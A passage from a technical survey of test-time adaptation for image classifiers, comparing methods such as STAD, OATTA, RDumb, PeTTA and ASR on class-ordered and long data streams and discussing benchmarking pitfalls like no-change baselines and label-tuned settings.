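The comparison seems to mix two kinds of test. STAD scored 85.50% on Yearbook with the classes mixed, but 86.25% on FMoW-Time with the classes in order. Schirmer and colleagues don't say which order they used for the second row, where the link is removed. Its 68.87% for FMoW-Time equals the complete method's average on mixed images. If the second row also used mixed images, removing the link made no difference on FMoW-Time, and the apparent 17-point loss comes only from class order. But the two 68.87% scores have different standard deviations, so the match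 could be a coincidence.

The Yearbook result is better evidence. Without the link, accuracy falls 20 points below the source model's, and a second version of STAD shows a similar drop. A prototype re-estimated from a single batch is evidently unreliable, at least with these features.

The second version replaces directions with full Gaussian distributions. It did slightly better on Yearbook, but the number of values it must store grows with the number of classes times the square of the number of features. On FMoW-Time that is about 65 million values, compared with about 63,000 for the standard version, so Schirmer and colleagues ran it only on Yearbook.

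Even the standard version is slow, taking 31 times as long per batch as the source model on FMoW-Time. LAME took three times as long as the source model, and TENT took six times as long. Schirmer and colleagues hadn't optimised their code, so the gap may shrink if the code is optimised.

STAD also needs tuning. Schirmer and colleagues set κₜ to 100 for mixed satellite images and to 1,000 for ordered ones, a choice that a user who doesn't know the order couldn't make. On Yearbook, STAD re-estimates the values it starts with, and they report that starting values from 50 to 5,000 changed accuracy by less than 0.01 points. On the other collections STAD keeps the values fixed, so the choice may matter more.

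### OATTA: learning which label follows which

NOTE and RoTTA are designed to undo the effects of order. OATTA, the method in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, instead learns how often one class follows another and uses this to correct uncertain predictions. It can be added to any model that outputs probabilities, including one that another TTA method is already adapting.

OATTA keeps a table A of transition probabilities. For each new image it multiplies two sets of probabilities:

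- The expected classes, πₜ = Aᵀ pₜ₋₁, given the corrected prediction pₜ₋₁ for the previous image.
- The model's own prediction qₜ for the new image.

It then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose a person wearing a motion sensor was just sitting, and the table gives an 80% chance of more sitting, 18% of walking and 2% of running. For the next signal, the model predicts 2% sitting, 45% walking and 53% running. The combined result is 15% sitting, 75% walking and 10% running, so the prediction changes from running to walking.

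OATTA updates the table after every prediction and gives uncertain predictions less weight. It counts transitions between the model's original predictions, not the corrected ones, because its corrections would otherwise count as evidence for the pattern that produced them.

The experiments used five data sets in their natural order: two sets of wildlife-camera photographs, activity recordings from HARTH, brain signals from sleeping people, and tweets labelled as positive or negative. Across three models per data set, OATTA raised average accuracy by 1.49 points. The gains were 1.5 to 2.0 points on tweets, 0.8 to 1.2 on activities and 0.1 to 1.3 on sleep stages. Adding OATTA to five kinds of predictor, including TENT and MEMO, raised accuracy in 72 of 75 comparisons.

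These improvements are modest but consistent, and part of the benefit is available without using the order of the inputs. Averaging the model's predictions over several altered copies of each input raised accuracy by 1.31 points. Combining this with the use of order raised it by 2.39 points, so the two methods mostly correct different mistakes.

The learned tables differed widely between the 150 Twitter users in the test. Some users tended to follow one positive tweet with another, while others stayed negative. A single table for everyone would have missed these differences, which is an argument for learning the table during use.

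OATTA adds very little computation. With ten classes, it needs about 700 arithmetic operations per image, while a ResNet-50 network needs 3.8 billion. The number of transition probabilities it has to learn could be a bigger obstacle. The data sets in these tests had at most 14 classes, but a model with 1,000 classes would have a million of these probabilities.

### The price of being wrong about the order

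A method that relies on temporal order can go wrong when the data has none, so OATTA has an optional gate that compares two forecasts of the model's next prediction. One uses the transition table, and the other uses only how common each class has been. If the first forecast hasn't been more accurate recently, the gate shifts the output back towards the model's own prediction.

The researchers tested the gate by resampling CIFAR-10.1, the set of 2,000 new photographs, into streams with different amounts of repetition. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the five predictors.

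| Chance that the next image has the same class | Average run | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random order) | 1.1 images | −0.15 | −3.92 |
| 50% | 2 images | +0.64 | −0.94 |
| 70% | 3.3 images | +1.57 | +2.72 |
| 90% | 10 images | +3.73 | +8.01 |
| 98% | 50 images | +6.35 | +12.23 |

Without the gate, OATTA loses almost four points on random streams. With ten classes, it has to estimate 100 transition probabilities from 2,000 images, so it can easily fit patterns that are due to chance. The gate removes nearly all of that loss but halves the gain on the most repetitive stream. The detailed comparison shows that the main controlled results include the gate, although one passage in the paper says they leave it out.

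Whether to use the gate depends on how likely the stream is to have a strong order. If a stream will either be random or have runs of about 50 images, leaving the gate out loses 3.8 points on a random stream and gains 5.9 on one with runs. Leaving it out is therefore better on average when the chance of runs is above about 39%. If the runs would average only 3.3 images, that chance has to be above about 77%. On the five naturally ordered data sets, the gate reduced the 1.49-point gain by only 0.1 points.

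NOTE involves a similar choice. If users know that the images are shuffled, they can skip the memory and let NOTE learn directly from each batch, with larger steps. Gong and colleagues found that this changed the error rate as follows:

| NOTE on shuffled images | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the memory | 20.1% | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Learning directly from each batch | 17.6% | 41.0% | 71.7% |

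Protecting against correlation therefore worsens results by 2.5 and 5.4 points on the first two sets and not at all on the third. Some of that loss may come from the smaller steps, because the two versions also used different learning rates. RoTTA seems to lose more. On shuffled single frames in the video benchmark, its error rate was 14 points higher than SHOT-IM's, although it was far lower on whole clips.

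Users can test for order without labels by checking whether the source model gives the same answer several times in a row more often than expected by chance. OATTA's gate runs a version of this check automatically.

The check's reliability depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions. On repetitive streams of heavily corrupted CIFAR-10-C images, OATTA's gain shrank as the underlying model's accuracy fell, reaching zero at an accuracy of about 48%. Below that, the transition table mostly recorded the model's mistakes, and using it made the predictions worse. The threshold comes from 15 corruptions of one ten-class image set, so it may differ elsewhere.

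## What shows up only on long streams?

The longest stream in the previous section had 750,000 images, equivalent to about seven hours of video at 30 frames a second. Some methods that work for that long fail later, even when the classes stay well mixed. One example is ETA, which is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the source model. On a 750,000-image stream of ImageNet-C corruptions, ETA was 43.8% accurate, compared with 18.0% for the source model. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran ETA on streams ten times as long and about equally difficult, where its accuracy averaged 1.1%.

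### How a model collapses when the classes are balanced

Early in adaptation, minimising entropy usually makes predictions more accurate as well as more confident. Later, the changes that improve both can run out, and further minimisation then raises confidence while lowering accuracy.

Press and colleagues reproduced this with a very small model. Their data had two features and two equally common classes. One feature separated the classes, and a corruption added noise mostly to the other. The model had a batch-normalisation layer and a linear classifier, and TENT adjusted only the layer's two scales. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. With much stronger noise, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because the model learned to base its confidence on the noise. A short test would have ended before the collapse. The model processed all 300,000 data points as a single batch,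 so an uneven mix of classes can't have caused it.

The model's scales also grew without limit, and the same happened in a full-sized network running ETA. But this growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so it can't serve as an early warning.

Wrong labels can also feed on themselves. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed a model that represents two classes by their means, μ₀ and μ₁. Whenever it assigns images to class 0, it moves its estimate of that class's mean towards them. If a share ε of those images really belong to class 1, the estimate heads for

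(1 − ε) μ₀ + ε μ₁

With true means of 0 and 2 and an ε of 10%, the estimate settles at 0.2. A constant ε therefore does limited harm. But the shifted estimate also moves the boundary towards class 1, so the model assigns more class 1 images to class 0. This raises ε and shifts the estimate further. Eventually, the model may assign every image to class 0.

A collapsing model tends to merge similar classes first. When RoTTA collapsed on a long CIFAR-10-C stream, it labelled almost every animal a deer and used "airplane" for vehicles.

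### Continuously Changing Corruptions

Before 2023, researchers usually studied long-term adaptation by testing models on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another, at the highest severity. The difficulty of such a stream changes abruptly, since a model that does well on brightened images may fail on noisy ones. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that adaptation has damaged the model or that a harder corruption has begun.

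Press and colleagues built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to remove this ambiguity:

1. They apply two corruptions to every image, each at a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. To calibrate the difficulty, they measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 photographs under every combination of two corruptions and two severities. This took 463 million corrupted images.
3. They then plan a path from one corruption to the next. Each step either weakens the old corruption by 0.25 or strengthens the new one by 0.25, and the path keeps the ResNet-50's accuracy as close as possible to a target.
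4. At each step they draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs, depending on the chosen speed, and crop and flip them at random.

The targets are 34% for the Easy level, 17% for Medium and 2% for Hard. Each level has nine runs of 7.5 million images each, covering three speeds and three orderings of the corruptions. On Medium at the middle speed, one corruption takes about 68,000 images to replace another, so a run contains about 110 such transitions.

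The source model's accuracy stays nearly level throughout, so a lasting fall in an adapted model's accuracy must come from adaptation. The table gives average accuracies for ResNet-50, with the joined ImageNet-C stream for comparison.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| BN | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
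| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

BN beats the source model at every level, so TENT's collapse must come from its weight updates. On the correlated CIFAR-10-C streams, by contrast, the batch statistics caused most of the accuracy loss. CoTTA collapses too, even though it randomly restores some of the original weights at every step.

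Length may not be the only reason ETA fails on CCC-Medium. Its average accuracy of 1.1% over 7.5 million images means about 82,000 correct answers. Even if they all came in the first 750,000 images, ETA's accuracy there would have been only 11%, far below its 43.8% on the joined stream of the same length. The overlapping corruptions probably made ETA collapse sooner. A 2026 re-run by Lim, Hwang and Lee, in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, found an average of 19.0% for ETA on Medium, which suggests a slower decline. That is slightly above the source model's accuracy, but ETA may still have collapsed, since a model with 45% accuracy for half the stream and 1% for the rest would average 23%.

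### RDumb: start again every 1,000 steps

RDumb runs ETA and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It does nothing else to prevent collapse, yet it had the highest accuracy in every column of the table.

The rule works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps. A model that restarts every 1,000 steps is therefore near its peak most of the time. On the same corruptions, the exact interval mattered little between 500 and 2,000 steps, with accuracy staying between 46.0% and 46.7%. Accuracy was only 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, which is too soon for ETA to reach its peak.

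The accuracy of EATA, the strongest competing method, depends more on the network. With the ViT-B/16 vision transformer, EATA reached 44.4% on the joined ImageNet-C stream, above the source model's 40.1%. On CCC-Medium it fell to 38.5%, below the source model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. Doubling EATA's penalty lowered its accuracy further, to 16.5%.

RDumb resets about 117 times in each run, discarding everything it has learned, and still does better than methods designed to preserve what they learn. Such a simple rule matched or beat the earlier methods, which suggests that their long-term memory had little value. The result doesn't discredit adaptation itself, because RDumb uses ETA's adaptation method. A new method for long streams should have to beat both regular resets and the source model.

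Resetting doesn't always improve accuracy. With a small Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb reached 8.0% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the source model. If adaptation lowers accuracy within the first 1,000 steps, the same drop can recur after each reset.

### Objections to RDumb, and a teacher that never changes

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) objected that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after resets and that someone has to choose the reset interval, a choice users can't check without labels.

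On CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and that the model then needed 214 batches on average to recover. Since only those resets require recovery, it takes up about 9% of the stream. Lim and colleagues conclude that it takes up a fifth, which would be true only if every reset lowered accuracy. The helpful resets raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, so the same interval between resets was too short at some moments and too long at others.

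Sójka and colleagues' alternative changes the teacher in student-and-teacher methods such as CoTTA and RoTTA. Normally the teacher slowly follows the student:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

Here β is usually 0.999. After n steps, the source model's weights make up a fraction βⁿ of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. A CCC run has about 117,000 steps. The student's mistakes still enter the teacher, though slow averaging delays this, and the teacher's predictions then train the student to repeat them.

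Sójka and colleagues set β to 1, so the teacher's weights never change, and take the final predictions from the student. They call this an *intransigent teacher*. The student can still learn something because it is trained to match the teacher across differently altered versions of an image. The teacher also keeps adapting its normalisation statistics. Fixing these statistics too lowered average accuracy by 5 to 11 points.

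They first tested the idea with two bare training objectives, one from CoTTA and one from AdaContrast, which trains features to be similar for altered versions of the same image. The table shows the student's accuracy.

| Objective and teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| CoTTA's, averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
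| CoTTA's, frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| AdaContrast's, averaged teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| AdaContrast's, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

The choice of teacher hardly matters after one pass, but after 20 passes the frozen teacher is ahead by about 15 to 23 points. By then, only the frozen teacher keeps the student above the source model on CCC-Medium.

The case for replacing RDumb is weaker. Sójka and colleagues also froze the teacher in complete methods and compared accuracy on five long tests, including CCC-Medium. These are the results with batches of 64:

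| Method | CCC-Medium | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| BN | 27.3% | 46.4% |
| AdaContrast, averaged teacher | 2.4% | 38.2% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 23.6% | 50.4% |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher | 8.3% | 42.7% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 26.3% | 45.1% |
| RoTTA, averaged teacher | 1.1% | 38.1% |
| RoTTA, frozen teacher | 21.7% | 46.1% |
| EATA | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| RDumb | 37.0% | 53.3% |

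Freezing the teacher prevents the worst failures, but on CCC none of the complete methods with a frozen teacher beats BN, which doesn't train. RDumb leads these methods by more than ten points on CCC and has the best overall average. With batches of only ten images, however, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher has a higher average than RDumb (48.8% against 46.2%).

A frozen teacher also limits how far the student can move. On a single pass through CIFAR-10-C, freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 82.2% to 68.6%, so someone who restarts the model every day might reasonably prefer the averaged teacher.

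### When the same conditions return

Conditions can recur in deployment, as dusk does every evening for a surveillance camera. To imitate this, Hoang and colleagues run a model through the same 15 corruptions 20 times without resetting it and compare its error rate across passes. Their images also arrive with classes bunched together, so a high error rate on the first pass reflects this correlation. If the error rate rises on later passes, the model has accumulated damage.

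Their own method, PeTTA, builds on RoTTA. It measures how far the average features of each class have moved from those of the source model, and converts this distance into a number γ between 0 and 1. PeTTA multiplies the teacher's normal update rate by 1 − γ, so at a γ of 0.8 the teacher updates at a fifth of its normal speed. As γ rises, PeTTA also strengthens a penalty on changes to the weights. An *anchor loss* pulls the model's predictions towards those of the source model. The table gives error rates.

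| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 54.1% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 32.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 22.8% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

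RoTTA did well on correlated streams in its original, single-pass test. When the test data is repeated, it falls behind the source model on the seventh visit to CIFAR-10-C, after about 900,000 images. TRIBE is the best method on CIFAR-10-C for all 20 visits, but Hoang and colleagues saw signs of collapse when they extended the test to 40 visits.

Most of PeTTA's stability comes from the anchor loss, which works much like a frozen teacher. On ImageNet-C, the average error rate was 93.4% without any safeguards, 92.9% with a fixed penalty on weight changes, 68.1% with the anchor loss alone and 60.5% with the full method. Keeping the predictions close to the source model's evidently matters more than keeping the weights close. PeTTA also needs feature statistics from the training data, or at least some similar unlabelled images.

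PeTTA's comparison with RDumb is doubtful. Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images. That is about 16 steps instead of 1,000, far too few for ETA to reach its peak. On CCC they reported error rates of 64% for PeTTA and 75% for RDumb. Both 2026 re-runs reverse that order. On CCC-Medium, Lim and colleagues measured *accuracies* of 22.6% for PeTTA and 39.4% for RDumb, and Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4% and 37.0%. The 13.4% for PeTTA is below the source model's accuracy.

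Recurring tests can also overstate how well a method works, because they repeat the images as well as the conditions. In Sójka and colleagues' experiments, CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 36.8% on a single pass to an average of 52.8% over 20 passes, the best result of any method, but its accuracy on CCC was only 8.3%. Part of the gain may come from adapting repeatedly to the same 5,000 or so photographs, which wouldn't happen with footage from a real camera.

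### Choosing when to reset, and how much

If conditions return, a full reset throws away something useful. Lim and colleagues' method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), therefore resets only when the model seems about to collapse, and often only in part. For each batch it averages the model's raw class scores, converts the average into probabilities p̄, and computes

concentration = Σ p̄ log p̄

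Prediction concentration is higher when the predictions favour a few classes. For a network with a linear last layer, it equals the inequity measure from *Adapt in the Wild* minus a constant. ASR resets layers when the concentration exceeds its running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and resets more layers when the excess is larger. It then pulls the weights that mattered most in earlier conditions back towards their past averages.

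Lim and colleagues added fixed and adaptive resets to ETA and to ROID, a 2024 method that continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA with fixed resets (RDumb) | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
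| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

ROID alone is slightly better than RDumb at every level, so later methods now beat the simple baseline. ASR adds two or three points on Easy and Medium and about seven to ten on Hard. The paper's headline improvement of 44% is relative, from 15.4% to 22.2%. Lim and colleagues tuned ASR's settings on part of a held-out CCC-Hard stream, which may favour it at that level. ROID takes 60% longer per batch with ASR.

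The advantage of partial resets is clearest when the same conditions recur. On four ImageNet-C corruptions repeated 20 times, ROID's accuracy with fixed resets was 35.6% on the first visit and 35.8% on the last, while with ASR it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. Irregular timing also hurts fixed resets. When Lim and colleagues randomly varied how long each corruption lasted on CCC-Hard, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

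*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) tried a simpler trigger, resetting the model when the entropy of its predictions departs sharply from its recent average. On CCC-Medium streams of one million images, this raised accuracy from RDumb's 41.6% to 44.2%. Almost all of the gain came when the corruptions changed quickly. Moving every weight only part of the way back gave no real improvement, unlike ASR's layer-by-layer resets. The study is small, and its text gives several different figures for the gain.

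Like inequity, these triggers can give false alarms on class-correlated batches. Lim and colleagues tested ASR on a stream grouped by class (δ = 0.1), and ROID with ASR lost only 0.4 points of accuracy. But ETA, which depends on batch statistics, scored 43.6% with or without the grouping, so the neighbouring images can't have been strongly correlated.

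## When do scores on time-ordered data mislead?

A method can score well on time-ordered data without handling drift, and it can score badly because the later data are harder for any model. Sorting images by class can also make them easier to classify. Researchers often tune methods with labels that users won't have, and most tests set no time limit for processing each batch. Any of these can change which method looks best.

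### Accuracy that comes from the order

In the 2024 tests by Schirmer and colleagues, LAME and STAD beat the source model on FMoW-Time only when the satellite images were sorted by class, so their gains came from the sorting rather than from adapting to changes in land use.

Sorting has a similar effect when the images do not drift over time. Schirmer and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10.1 and on ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The figures are accuracies.

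| Method | FMoW-Time, mixed | FMoW-Time, sorted | ImageNetV2, mixed | ImageNetV2, sorted | CIFAR-10.1, mixed | CIFAR-10.1, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 68.94% | 68.94% | 63.18% | 63.18% | 88.25% | 88.25% |
| T3A | 66.77% | 66.83% | 62.86% | 63.47% | 88.28% | 89.00% |
| LAME | 68.32% | 83.05% | 63.15% | 80.47% | 88.20% | 92.42% |
| STAD | 68.87% | 86.25% | 62.39% | 81.46% | 88.42% | 92.23% |

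Sorting raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 17 points for LAME and 19 for STAD, more than it does on the satellite images. Schirmer and colleagues explain that a sorted batch contains fewer classes to confuse. ImageNetV2 has about ten photographs per class, so a sorted batch of 64 covers only about seven of the 1,000 classes. A method that roughly identifies those seven can rule out most of the wrong answers.

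The size of the gain also depends on choices the researcher makes outside the method, such as the batch size and the length of each run of images. On sorted images from EVIS and FMoW-Time, for example, STAD did best with batches of about 16.

### The no-change classifier

Data stream researchers had met a similar problem a decade earlier. In *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (2013), Bifet, Read and colleagues examined a popular test called Electricity. It has 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian power market, and the task is to predict whether the price will go up or down relative to its average over the previous 24 hours.

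A *no-change classifier* ignores the inputs and repeats the last label it saw. On the Electricity dataset, it is right 85.3% of the time. Bifet and colleagues collected the published accuracies of 16 methods designed for changing data and found that only six were higher. One of those six was measured on only part of the data.

The usual simple baseline is to predict the most common class every time. To see when the no-change classifier beats it, suppose there are two classes and the rarer one makes up a share b of the stream. Let s be the chance that an example of the rarer class is followed by another. The stream leaves the rarer class b(1 − s) of the time, and over a long stream it must enter that class equally often. The no-change classifier is wrong at each switch, so the two error rates are:

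- No-change classifier: 2b(1 − s)
- Most common class: b

The no-change classifier is therefore better whenever s is above one half. On Electricity, where b is 0.42 and s is 0.83, its error rate is about 14%, compared with 42% for always predicting the common class. On an ozone dataset, high-ozone days make up 3% of the data and only 11% of them are followed by another, so always predicting the common class works better than predicting no change. A test needs both baselines because it isn't obvious beforehand which will be harder to beat.

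Bifet and colleagues also proposed a score that counts only improvement over the no-change classifier:

κ⁺ = (p − p_nc) / (1 − p_nc)

Here p is the method's accuracy and p_nc is the no-change classifier's. A perfect method scores 1, and one that matches the no-change classifier scores 0. On Electricity, an accuracy of 88.0% gives a κ⁺ of 0.18, while 76.6% gives −0.59. MOA, a software package for data-stream research, includes both the no-change classifier and the score, as its *temporal dependency in classification* explains.

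### Shortcuts in online continual learning

Neural networks can learn the same trick. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict the labels for each new batch, then receive the true labels and learn from them. They used two collections of real photos in upload order. CGLM has 10,788 landmarks to recognise, and CLOC has 39 million photos to assign to more than 700 places.

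A "blind" classifier that predicts the most common of the last few labels without using the image was right 50% of the time on CGLM and 17% on CLOC. On CGLM, it did best when it copied only the last label, perhaps because people often upload several photographs of one landmark together.

Hammoud and colleagues then built a network, OverAdapt, that was meant to overfit. It kept its image features fixed and trained only its last layer, using only the newest images. They measured its accuracy on the next batch and, after the stream ended, on separate test images from the whole period:

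| Collection | Accuracy on the next batch | Accuracy on the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| CGLM | 82% | 5% |
| CLOC | 27% | 1% |

On CGLM, OverAdapt beat the best existing method by more than 30 points on the usual measure, although by the end it had forgotten almost everything it had learned.

Their remedy is *near-future accuracy*, which tests the model on images S steps later instead of on the next batch. They choose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does little better than chance, so that the test images are no longer related to the latest labels but have had little time to drift. Under this measure, the best methods were those designed to remember old data, an advantage that testing on the next batch had hidden.

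TTA methods receive no labels, so they can't copy the last one, but a stream sorted by class is just as predictable. On sorted ImageNetV2, a no-change classifier, which predicts the previous image's label, would be wrong only about once per class. That is about 1,000 errors in 10,000 images, or 90% accuracy, compared with 81.46% for STAD.

A fairer baseline for TTA would use the source model's predictions instead of true labels. For example, it could assign each image the class the source model predicted most often over the last 15 images. Suppose the source model is right 69% of the time, as on FMoW-Time, and its errors are independent and equally common in every class. The vote would then be right at least 94% of the time in the middle of a long run of one class. Real gains would be smaller, because voting lowers accuracy on any class the model usually gets wrong. Schirmer and colleagues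 didn't include this baseline, so we don't know how much of the gain on sorted images requires more than a vote.

Near-future accuracy could also be adapted to TTA. A researcher could freeze a copy of the adapted model at intervals and test it on images from later in the stream, after the classes have changed. This test would detect the damage TENT causes during a long run of one class, before the stream reached the next class.

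### When using the order is fair

It can still be reasonable to use the order of the data. If a wildlife camera takes 20 photographs of the same deer, a method that recognises the repetition will make fewer mistakes, and its users will benefit. Bifet and colleagues themselves proposed a wrapper that adds temporal information to the inputs of an ordinary classifier. This is reasonable in a power market, because the last price is known when the next prediction is due.

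A gain from order is useful only if the stream in use has the same kind of order as the test stream and the method has the same information it had in the test. LAME and STAD meet the information condition, since neither uses labels. They are less likely to meet the order condition, because few real streams show every image of one class before moving to the next.

Gains on more natural streams are a better guide to the likely benefit. LAME gained an average of 6.7 points in 2022 on tests made mostly from real video, and OATTA gained 1.49 points on naturally ordered data. Both gains are far below the 15 to 19 points that LAME and STAD gained from sorting the satellite images and ImageNetV2.

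It is a mistake to present such a gain as evidence that a method handles drift. Running the same data once with the classes mixed and once in order separates the two effects. The difference in score between the method and the source model on the mixed data shows how well the method copes with drift. The further change when the images are in order shows how much the method gains or loses from correlation.

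### When later data are harder to classify

A drop in accuracy over time doesn't prove that a model has fallen behind. Photographs from later years might be blurrier, or the classes might have grown more alike, so that even a newly trained model would do worse. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) therefore compare an old model with one trained on the test period itself. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy on period τ of a model trained on period t, their basic measure is

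g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

They cap this ratio at 1. Their Temporal Adaptation Score extends it to the next n periods. It divides the old model's average accuracy over those periods by the average accuracy of models trained on each one.

Their main example comes from Yearbook. Around 1970, one model's accuracy was about 99% on portraits from its training period but 77% on later ones. Its adaptation score was still about 90%. Since the score is 77% divided by the accuracy of newly trained models, those models must have reached only about 86%:

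77 / 0.90 ≈ 86

On this reading, about 13 points of the 22-point drop came from harder portraits, and only nine from the model being out of date.

However, the newly trained models in this example used the same learning method as the old one, and other methods in the study appear to have performed much better on the later portraits. The table estimates the accuracy of a newly trained model for each method by dividing the method's lowest accuracy on later portraits by its lowest adaptation score. This works if both lows came from the same training year, but Iovine and colleagues don't say whether they did. MoCo+SML, the method from the example above, learns image features without labels and adds a classifier designed for data streams.

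| Method | Lowest accuracy on later portraits | Lowest adaptation score | Implied accuracy when newly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo+SML | 76.8% | 89.3% | 86% |
| SI | 73.3% | 75.8% | 97% |
| ERM | 70.3% | 73.1% | 96% |
| CORAL | 61.3% | 82.5% | 74% |

If ERM could reach 96% with up-to-date training, the portraits weren't especially hard. MoCo+SML was worse at learning them, which is partly why its adaptation score was high. CORAL is a clearer example of the problem because its lowest score is nine points higher than ERM's, even though its lowest accuracy is nine points lower.

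Dividing every method's accuracy by that of the best newly trained model would prevent this. With 97% as the common reference, the ratios would be about 79% for MoCo+SML, 76% for SI, 73% for ERM and 63% for CORAL. The reference would still fall in years when the data are harder for every method, so the score would still correct for that difficulty, as it is meant to.

Even the best newly trained model may score below what is achievable. Yearbook has only about 400 portraits per year on average, so a model trained on a single year may do worse than an older model trained on several. Capping the ratio at 1 hides these cases. Training the reference model on earlier years as well as the test year would make it stronger.

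*Tracking Adaptation Time* also proposes two measures of how long a model lasts:

- The Stability Horizon is the longest gap, in years, at which an old model still has at least a fraction δ of a newly trained model's accuracy.
- The Drift Horizon adds up the yearly differences between a model's later accuracy and its original accuracy, ignoring small ones, and records when the total passes a threshold.

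On FMoW-Time, a fine-tuned model had an average Stability Horizon of 5.1 years. But this figure used a δ of 0.6, so a model with 20% accuracy would count as stable even when a new one could reach 33%. Few users would accept that loss, so a δ of 0.9 would be more informative.

The same model's average Drift Horizon of 6.4 years is harder to interpret. The test followed each model for only six years and recorded a 7 if the total never passed the threshold, which happened for eight of the ten starting years. The average therefore mostly reflects when the test stopped. The measure also uses raw accuracy, so harder data or even an improvement in accuracy can push the total past the threshold.

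All three measures need labels for every period, and the adaptation score and Stability Horizon also need a newly trained model for each period. They suit benchmarks, where the labels already exist, but users can't use them to detect when a deployed model has gone out of date.

For TTA, the most useful comparison would be the share of the recoverable loss that a method recovers:

(adapted − source) / (newly trained − source)

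In the 1970 example, the source model's accuracy was 77% and a newly trained model's was about 86%. A TTA method that reached 81.5% would recover half of the nine points available but close only a fifth of the original 22-point gap.

### Settings chosen with labels

Researchers can tune a method with the test labels, as Schirmer and colleagues did, but users can't, and poorly matched settings can greatly reduce performance. In 2022, Boudiaf and colleagues found that TENT lost 66 points when they ran it with settings tuned for a different scenario. Their 12 scenarios combined three versions of ImageNet with balanced or unbalanced classes and with shuffled or correlated images. The losses were greatest when the images were correlated or the classes were unbalanced.

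As a compromise, Boudiaf and colleagues then chose the settings with the best average over the 12 scenarios and kept them for seven new tests. The table gives average accuracy for two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, trained by different organisations. They tuned the methods on the first network.

| Method | Version used for tuning | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 52.07% | 53.39% |
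| BN | 49.31% | 50.43% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 52.17% | 45.53% |
| SHOT-IM | 52.11% | 50.77% |
| TENT | 49.74% | 28.54% |
| LAME | 55.70% | 57.74% |

With compromise settings, no method that changes the network improved on the source model by more than 0.1 points. On the second version, TENT was 25 points less accurate than the source model, even though the two source models were about equally accurate. LAME kept its advantage on both. It never changes the network, so it has no step size to tune, only its measure of similarity between images.

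A method's settings can greatly affect its accuracy, even on shuffled images. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced TTAB, a benchmark that runs 11 methods in one framework. They varied the step size and the number of steps per batch on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Poor choices lowered accuracy by up to 59.2 points for TENT and 64.4 for SHOT.

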